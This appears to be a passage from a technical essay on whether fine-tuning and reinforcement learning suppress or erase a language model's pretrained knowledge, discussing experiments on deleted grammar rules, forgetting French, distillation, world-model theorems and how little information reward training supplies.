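Three measurements followed what happened to the deleted rules. The first was how often the network used them when it generated sequences freely. The second replaced one expansion in a sequence x with a deleted synonym, giving the altered sequence Rx, and compared the network's standardised activations ĥ for the two:

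$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(Rx)\big]$$

Here d is the number of activations. A value near 1 means the network still treats the two expansions as the same symbol. The third measurement was how well the network, given a context full of deleted rules, predicted a final token that conformed to the remaining rules. To do this well, the network had to interpret rules it no longer used.

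The deleted rules' share of the network's output quickly fell from about half to nearly zero at every level. But its representations stayed almost unchanged, and it could still use the deleted rules to interpret a context. Both declined at about the same time, but only after orders of magnitude more training.

### Two kinds of change in the weights

The quick suppression began with the simplest rules. The time it took at level ℓ was roughly proportional to

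$$t_\ell \propto m_{\text{keep}}^{\,\ell/2}$$

where m_keep is the number of expansions that remain for each symbol. With three remaining, suppression at the top level took about five times as long as at the bottom. Luo and colleagues explain this by considering only the first training step, with the network's internal features held fixed. The size of that step depends on how much deleting the rules changes the probability of the next token. A high-level rule can lead to many different tokens, so deleting it changes the probability of any one of them less, and the network gets a weaker signal. The argument is sound for the lowest level, but Luo and colleagues say that why the same formula works higher up is an open problem.

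The slow forgetting seems to have a different cause. Each batch of training examples pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, and these random pushes add up even when training no longer needs the weights to change. The optimiser, Adam, makes each step about as large as the learning rate η. If every step points the same way, the weights move a distance of about ηt after t steps. If the steps point in random directions, they move only about η√t. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore

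$$t_{\text{steady}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

At a tenth of the learning rate, a steady change takes 10 times as many steps and a random one takes 100 times as many. Across the three learning rates that Luo and colleagues compared, the time to suppression scaled like a steady change, and the time to lose the representations scaled like a random one. Late in training, the distance of the weights from their pretrained values also grew roughly with the square root of time, as it would in a random walk.

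To confirm that suppression wasn't eroding the representations, the researchers changed the loss to ignore tokens to which the network already assigned very low probability. The network then stopped suppressing the deleted rules any further, but the rules' representations decayed just as before.

Developers can speed up or slow down this decay without changing the behaviour they are training. *Weight decay*, a common method that shrinks the weights a little at every step, moves them away from their pretrained values θ₀. Luo and colleagues compared it with a pull towards θ₀:

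$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta \qquad \text{or} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda\,(\theta_0 - \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights and λ sets the strength. Strong weight decay destroyed the representations of the deleted rules earlier, after about 1/(ηλ) steps. A weak pull towards the pretrained weights delayed this destruction, and a strong one prevented it for the whole run. The network stopped generating the deleted rules at about the same time in every case. Two models can thus behave alike after fine-tuning but differ greatly in the knowledge they retain.

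### Losing French

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with real languages. They trained a transformer with 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then continued training on English alone. French almost disappeared from its output well before 100 steps.

To test whether the network still understood French, researchers compared its representations of ordinary French sentences with those of the same sentences with their words shuffled. A network that understands a language should represent the two differently. After about 100 steps, the two sets of representations began to look much more alike. Until then, retraining on both languages had restored French immediately, but afterwards recovery was significantly slower. Results were similar for English and Turkish, which have much less grammar in common.

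The two stages came in the same order as in the invented grammar, but the second came much sooner. The network had learned French over 100,000 steps of bilingual training, and that knowledge began to erode after about 100 steps of English, or 3.3 million tokens. The slow stage therefore may not be slow compared with real post-training. It is unclear how these times scale with model size. In coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, Luo and colleagues saw two separate stages only in some cases, when they trained the models to use particular styles of formatting.

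All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and Luo and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. Random drift could also occur in reinforcement learning, where each update depends on a small sample of responses. But developers often use much lower learning rates for it, 50 times lower in the crosscoder comparison. If drift followed the same rule in both kinds of training, that difference alone would make forgetting take 2,500 times as many steps. Training a model on its own responses also tends to keep it closer to where it started.

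### One stage after another

Small losses could accumulate over successive stages of post-training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, trained models of one to seven billion parameters on a series of subjects. After each stage they measured the effective rank of the activations as a share of its maximum. They also gave each model a small, fixed amount of training on a new task and measured how well it did. These are the results for one series:

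| After | Score on the trained subject | Effective rank | Score on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.2 | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 62.8 | 0.71 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 67.5 | 0.66 | 66.8 |
| Code | 66.9 | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 70.1 | 0.58 | 60.7 |

The last column measures how readily a model can learn something new, which is close to what goal-general knowledge is supposed to provide. It fell by about ten points over four stages, while the models mostly improved at what they were learning.

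This is weak evidence about what causes the decline. Effective rank and the score on new tasks both fell as the number of stages rose, so the fall in one may not have caused the fall in the other. The stages used SFT and, in some series, a method like DPO, but no reinforcement learning. Most runs trained only a small set of added weights. Liu and colleagues give few details of individual results. They acknowledge that the strongest evidence would come from directly reducing the collapse and testing whether models then learn new tasks better.

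### Probes, prompts and retraining

The invented grammar helps show what each test detects, because its rules are known and the network goes from suppressing rules to erasing them in a single run. Besides comparing activations, Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify symbols in sequences that used only the remaining rules, then tested it on sequences that used deleted rules. They also prompted the network with half a sequence containing deleted rules, and retrained it on the full grammar.

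| Test | After suppression, before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Free generation | Deleted rules almost never appear | Deleted rules almost never appear |
| Linear probe | Still recognises the deleted rules | Accuracy falls |
| Prompt containing deleted rules | Network understands it, but continues with the remaining rules | Network often writes a continuation that doesn't fit |
| Retraining on the full grammar | Higher-level rules return much faster than a new network learns them | Most of this advantage is gone |

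When a prompt fails to bring back a behaviour, that is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour was erased. The network interpreted the deleted rules in its prompt correctly and still didn't use them. Success would be better evidence that the skill remained, since a short prompt seldom contains enough information to teach a complex skill from nothing.

Probes have the opposite weakness, because they can find knowledge that the network no longer uses. Results can also depend on what researchers measure. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on four separate tasks and compared its activations on the same text before and after. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, stayed at 0.96 or above. Chopra then broke the activations down into more specific features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool similar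 to a crosscoder but trained on a single network. The similarity of these features fell as low as 0.56 in a late layer. Many features switch on only above a threshold, so a slight change in the activations can flip some of them. Comparing features can therefore exaggerate changes, although comparing only the overall direction of the activations can hide them.

Retraining is the test closest to what matters for a new goal, but slow recovery can be a sign of strong suppression rather than forgetting. In the grammar experiment, relearning the deleted rules began to take longer while the linear probe could still detect them almost perfectly. Longer fine-tuning had made the rules less and less probable, which took more steps to undo. At the lowest level, a network that had suppressed a rule always took longer to recover it than a new network took to learn it.

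This offers one way to reconcile the intact representations in the grammar with the RLHF models' failure to catch up in *Predicting vs. Acting*. Li and colleagues gave the base models the same further training as the RLHF models, so an RLHF model had to improve faster than its base model to close the gap. It could have regained everything RLHF had suppressed and still have been behind. Alternatively, months of post-training on large amounts of data could have taken the models well into the stage where representations drift, as the bilingual network's did after only 100 steps. The published comparison fits both explanations.

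A better test would track recovery throughout retraining and include the comparisons that Luo and colleagues used for French. They retrained the fine-tuned network alongside one that had never learned French and one with random weights, and used the original bilingual network as the target. If a chat model recovered quickly on text left out of retraining, that would suggest its knowledge had been suppressed. If it learned no faster than a model that had never known the subject, it would be much more likely that the knowledge had been erased.

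Even then, perplexity would be an imprecise measure of lost knowledge because it averages over every token, including those that reflect web page layouts, particular authors' habits and advertising copy. A chat model could become permanently worse at predicting all of these and still know as much chemistry as before. It could also forget a rare chemistry fact with no visible effect on the average.

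## How far longer or broader reward training would go

Researchers have mostly studied reinforcement learning in short runs on one kind of problem, but leading developers train for much longer and on many kinds of task. Longer training gives a model more time to lose knowledge that doesn't help it earn reward, while training on more kinds of task makes more of its knowledge useful for earning reward.

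### A game with a win button

In the forum dispute about the Othello networks, one participant claimed that an agent fully optimised for reward may have an arbitrarily poor world model, however complicated its environment is. If Othello had a button that let the first player win immediately, the optimal agent would press it on the first move and would not need to know how discs change colour. Chess endgame databases are a real example. They play perfectly when few pieces are left, but they contain no concepts of chess. The program that built them needed the rules, but the finished database stores only the results.

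Another reader suggested training a network on legal moves first, freezing its layers, and adding new layers that learn to win. The frozen layers would still represent the board, but the new layers would not have to use that representation if a simpler rule won just as many games.

The opposing side replied that real training doesn't reach the limit. Developers stop training a language model long before it converges, because the remaining improvement isn't worth the computation. On this view, the result depends on how gradient descent changes a particular starting network in the time available. Networks can also implement the same optimal policy in different ways. Two networks might choose identical moves in a board game, one by working out the state of the board and the other by rules of thumb, so a theorem about the optimal policy can't show which kind of network training produces.

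The win-button argument correctly shows that the reward doesn't require knowledge of the board, and value equivalence implies the same. But it is weaker evidence that a model will forget what it knows. Suppose a pretrained network that knows Othello discovers the button. Once it presses the button in every game, all its attempts earn the same reward, so every GRPO advantage is zero and the reward stops changing the weights. The reward then neither preserves nor removes the network's knowledge of the board. That knowledge would have to disappear before the network reached the optimum, or through something else, such as weight decay or slow drift from continued training on other tasks.

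The participant who proposed the button conceded much of this for large models. If someone trained GPT-5 to control a robot, the training would probably never go far enough to discard most of what the model knew. A model that large has plenty of capacity, and its earlier training on many tasks favoured keeping abilities that might be useful later.

### What a distilled model would inherit

The concession came with a warning about *distillation*, in which developers train one model to reproduce the outputs of another, usually to get a cheaper or faster model. A small controller distilled from the robot's language model might never acquire most of that model's knowledge.

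Dalla Riva's result about next-token loss applies here too, with the teacher's outputs in place of the text. The student can merge several states without increasing its loss if the teacher's outputs are the same in all of them. In the room with the locked door, a teacher whose job is to get through the door gives the same commands whether the walls are red or blue. A student that sees only those commands can match them perfectly without representing colour, even though the teacher could have described the walls if someone had asked.

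How much general knowledge the student ends up with therefore depends heavily on the range of prompts. If developers also distil the teacher's answers to questions about science and history, the student has to keep far more. It also depends on whether the student starts as a copy of a pretrained model, which would have to lose its general knowledge, or as a small network with random weights, which starts without any.

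Developers now use distillation to build their main models as well as their cheap ones. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes a recipe that spread during 2026. Developers start from one supervised model, use reinforcement learning to train a specialist teacher for each of several domains, and then distil all the teachers into a single student using the student's own outputs. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced the method, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it. It carries less risk than the robot controller because the teachers cover many subjects and on-policy training tends to limit forgetting. Still, the distillation loss protects only knowledge that affects some teacher's output on the prompts developers chose.

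The forum participant worried about safety research in particular. Someone might examine a distilled model to find out what it has learned, or try to build a safety rule from its internal concepts, and find that the small model lacks concepts its teacher model had.

### Goals that require a world model

An agent with a win button has a single goal, which it can reach in one step. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, however it was trained.

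They assume an environment with a finite set of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions deterministically from the history and the goal. The simplest goals are to be in one of a set of states now, at the next step, or eventually. A composite goal requires the agent to complete a chain of these simple goals in a fixed order, or any one of several such chains. Its *depth* n is the number of simple goals in the longest chain. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

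The agent doesn't have to be optimal. It only needs a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible policy, for every goal of depth up to n:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi')$$

If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. From the policy of any such agent with n above 1, an algorithm can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

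$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between two outcomes, and an observer infers from its choice which one is more likely. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that is easy to follow. Suppose the key to the locked door works 70% of the time. The agent will try it ten times, with the door locking again after each success, and its goal is for the key to work either exactly r times or exactly r + 1 times. It must choose one of these counts with its first action. Seven successes are more likely than six or eight, so an optimal agent switches from the higher count to the lower one when r reaches 7. From this switch, an observer can conclude that the key works between 7/11 and 8/11 of the time, or about 64% to 73%. With 100 tries, the range narrows to between 69.3% and 70.3%.

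The observer can recover the model from the agent's choices alone, without its weights or activations, so the policy must contain that information. This conclusion is stronger than most probing experiments can support, because the recovered model predicts the effects of actions rather than only describing the current state.

The guarantee may not cover rare events. With a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound is 0.068 for the key's 70% probability. For a transition that happens once in a thousand attempts, the bound is about 0.005, nearly five times the transition's probability, so the agent may not represent that transition at all. Next-token prediction has a similar weakness with rare distinctions.

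Richens and colleagues also show that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about a given transition probability. The agent they construct is optimal for every goal about the very next state, whatever that probability is. The win-button agent is an extreme example of this.

Their experiments tested agents that break the theorem's assumptions. The researchers trained agents on random experience of an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on at least some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The models recovered from these agents were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents could handle.

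The theorem doesn't show how an agent uses the information, or even that the agent uses it to plan. It also covers only fully observed environments, while a language model searching the web or editing a large program sees only a small part of its environment at any time. An agent could also meet the theorem's conditions without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. It would need that causal knowledge to cope with a changed environment, though not to pursue new goals in the same environment.

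Even so, the result limits premise 4 of the argument for goal-general knowledge. The proof works with competence at just n well-chosen composite goals, and an accurate model of the environment's transitions is enough, in principle, to plan for any goal in that environment. Reward training can therefore require knowledge that serves goals outside the training set.

### One transition at a time

Lu and colleagues argue that no realistic agent is competent at everything, and they prove a version of this for agents that fall short of optimal and act only on their current state and goal. For any failure rate below 1, there is a goal deep enough that such an agent will fail at a higher rate, because small errors compound over long chains of steps. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best policy to complete each of 500 successive steps is less than 1% as likely to complete them all.

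They therefore examine each transition separately, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. If the agent's failure rate on those goals is at most δ, and δ is below 0.5, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

With a failure rate of 1% and a depth of 100, the bound for the key is about 0.007, compared with about 0.065 from the general formula in the earlier theorem. The new bound isn't always tighter. At a failure rate of 10%, its second term stays at about 0.026 however deep the goals are, whereas the earlier bound keeps shrinking as depth increases if the agent sustains that failure rate. The certification algorithm also takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent against a known environment but can't be used to learn how an unknown one works.

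The local version makes it easier to separate the amount of reward training from its breadth. Millions more attempts to get through the door could make an agent's model of the key more accurate, but the agent would have no reason to learn how wall colour behaves unless it was also given a goal such as reaching a red room. Similarly, a network choosing between two levers can learn simply to pull the left one if that lever always gives the reward. If the rewarded lever changes from time to time and the network can see its past rewards, it does better by tracking which lever currently gives the reward.

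Commercial training is already fairly broad. Lambert reproduces data from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, with a million attempts at tasks that included following instructions, answering questions about images, science, web research and software engineering. The median attempt at a software engineering task lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns. The immediate-outcome exception doesn't apply to tasks like these. But the tasks mostly reward work that a computer can carry out and check, so a fact about medieval trade matters only if a question involves it.

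### How much of training is reinforcement learning

According to Premise 1, most of a model's knowledge comes from next-token prediction. This was easier to accept when prediction used nearly all the training computation. In June 2025, Patel and Kourabi wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that AI companies generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining.

By November 2026, Lambert was presenting very different figures, based on an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm estimates that pretraining falls from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections.

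These are shares of all the computing the two companies do, so they don't show how computing is divided when training a single model. Epoch AI, a research group, found that final training runs used only a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest goes to work such as experiments. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development, with less than a third going to serve customers.

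Evidence about individual models is scarcer. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, the coding company Cursor said that post-training its Composer 1.5 model took more computing than pretraining the base model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training drove 18 months of improvement.

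The amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a model learns, though. Nearly all the computing in pretraining goes into calculating predictions and updating weights on existing text, while much of it in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, which may run to millions of tokens each. Lambert also lists the computing used to run other language models as graders and to monitor a model's reasoning during training. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the process being monitored.

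### Bits per episode

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same shift in training. OpenAI scaled up pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and since then the growth has come mainly from reinforcement learning. The paper attributes reinforcement learning's inefficiency to how little information a reward contains.

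If a model's reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average information in the reward is the entropy of the outcome, which is at most 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, it is only about 0.08 bits. An attempt might take 10,000 tokens, and the model receives the reward only at the end. If the same model had an average loss of 2 bits per token in pretraining, a text of that length would give it 20,000 bits of feedback.

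The comparison exaggerates the gap. Most of the 20,000 bits are irreducible entropy, such as an author's arbitrary choice between two synonyms, and teach the model nothing it can use elsewhere. If only 1% of them reflected something learnable, the advantage would fall from 20,000 to 200. A reward may also be more relevant to an agent's work than most text, and graders that score individual steps can provide more than one bit per attempt.

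Even with these corrections, reward is a very slow way to learn facts. One sentence of text can supply all 27 bits of an eight-digit code that a model has never seen. A model rewarded only for the correct code would need about 50 million guesses on average to find it, even if it never repeated one. An agent with a search engine will more likely learn to look the code up, which is a useful skill but leaves the fact outside its weights. Error messages and search results contain a lot of information, but the usual policy-gradient loss trains a model only on what it writes, so the model isn't directly scored on predicting them.

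Reinforcement learning can alter behaviour, or disturb existing representations, far more than you would expect from the number of bits in the rewards. The random rewards in Che and colleagues' household experiments carried no information about the tasks but greatly changed the agent's behaviour. One success can make every token of a long response more likely, whether or not that token contributed.

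### Whether reward training adds abilities

If rewards contain so little information, perhaps reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only selects among things that the pretrained model could already do. The algorithm needs at least one successful attempt to learn from. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes a success is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

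In groups of eight attempts, about 8% of groups contain a success if the success rate is 1%, but only about one group in 125,000 does if the rate is one in a million. RLVR training made Tülu 3.1 worse at competition mathematics when tested with 256 attempts at each problem, which suggests that the training had concentrated on methods the model already favoured. Models trained this way still mostly reason in recognisable English, so they seem to rely heavily on what they learned from text.

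But selection can produce abilities that the original model had only in a trivial sense. If a task has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. A few thousand samples would probably include no successes, so training couldn't get started. The model would complete a five-step task made of similar steps about 3% of the time, often enough for training to start. If training on short tasks raises the success rate at each step to 95%, and the improvement carries over to longer tasks, the model will complete the 20-step task about 36% of the time.

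Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. Some researchers ask whether the base model would ever produce the right answer given enough attempts, and others ask whether anyone could get it to do so in practice. The practical question matters more for an agent with a new goal.

Recent commercial results suggest that more reinforcement learning still improves models that have already had a lot of it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes further training of this kind on Kimi K3, a heavily reinforcement-trained model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The model's score rose from 44.2% to 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, a coding benchmark, and from 21.5% to 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests command-line work. These scores are evidence of useful improvement but not of new skills, because they don't show whether Kimi K3 could have solved the additional problems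 with more attempts.

A cleaner test would vary pretraining and reinforcement learning separately. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does this with chess, because it requires planning over many moves and a program can check each one. Earlier work had found that the gains from post-training can level off as developers scale up both stages. According to the chess study, this needn't mean that pretraining hinders reinforcement learning. A model that already solves 90% of problems can gain at most ten percentage points, however well the later training works.

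Premise 1 therefore seems more likely to hold for facts than for skills. Reinforcement learning is a slow way to learn chemistry, but an agent that completes thousands of long projects may learn things that pretraining text seldom describes, such as how often its own code fails and when to abandon a plan. Such knowledge could also serve many goals.

### When the reward is a prediction

The boundary between pretraining and reward training is also becoming less clear. Developers now include worked reasoning and records of AI agents in the later part of pretraining, as the K2 Team did. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but some of this text comes from models already trained with reward, so predicting it requires distinctions that mattered for earning that reward.

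Dalla Riva's result implies that other necessary distinctions stay necessary when such text is added, though they can matter less to the loss. In the earlier example, ignoring wall colour raised the loss by about 0.0053 bits per token. If developers replace half the text with agent records that never depend on colour, the increase falls to about 0.0027. A limited network might then use the capacity it would have spent tracking colour for something else.

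Reinforcement learning can also train a model to predict. A model could reason for a while, guess the next token, and receive a reward of 1 if the guess is correct. The algorithm is the same as for a mathematics problem, but the training can now cover every subject that people write about. Che and colleagues did something similar, using GRPO to reward a model for predicting what a household action would reveal.

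The form of the reward still matters. Suppose the next token after "The room felt" is "warm" with probability 0.9 in red rooms and 0.6 in blue ones, and "cold" otherwise. A model that earns a reward for correct guesses should always guess "warm", so it has no need to tell the rooms apart. Under next-token prediction, merging them would cost about 0.09 bits in each such context. A different reward would remove this difference. If the model states a distribution Q and its reward is the log-probability it gave to the true token, its expected reward is

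$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[\log Q(y)]$$

The reward is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, and it is largest when the model's distribution Q equals the true distribution P. Reinforcement learning on this reward therefore requires the model to make exactly the same distinctions as ordinary pretraining does.

MuZero, the opposite case, trains its network by gradient descent to match targets, much as a language model learns in pretraining, but the targets are rewards, values and policies. Its loss is decision-aware because of those targets, not because of the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Developers can also mix the two kinds of target in one run. The forum participant who proposed the win button thought this could easily prevent forgetting, by adding a loss term that scores the agent on reconstructing the state of the world. An Othello agent trained this way would still press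 the button on its first move, but it would also have to reconstruct the positions of the discs.
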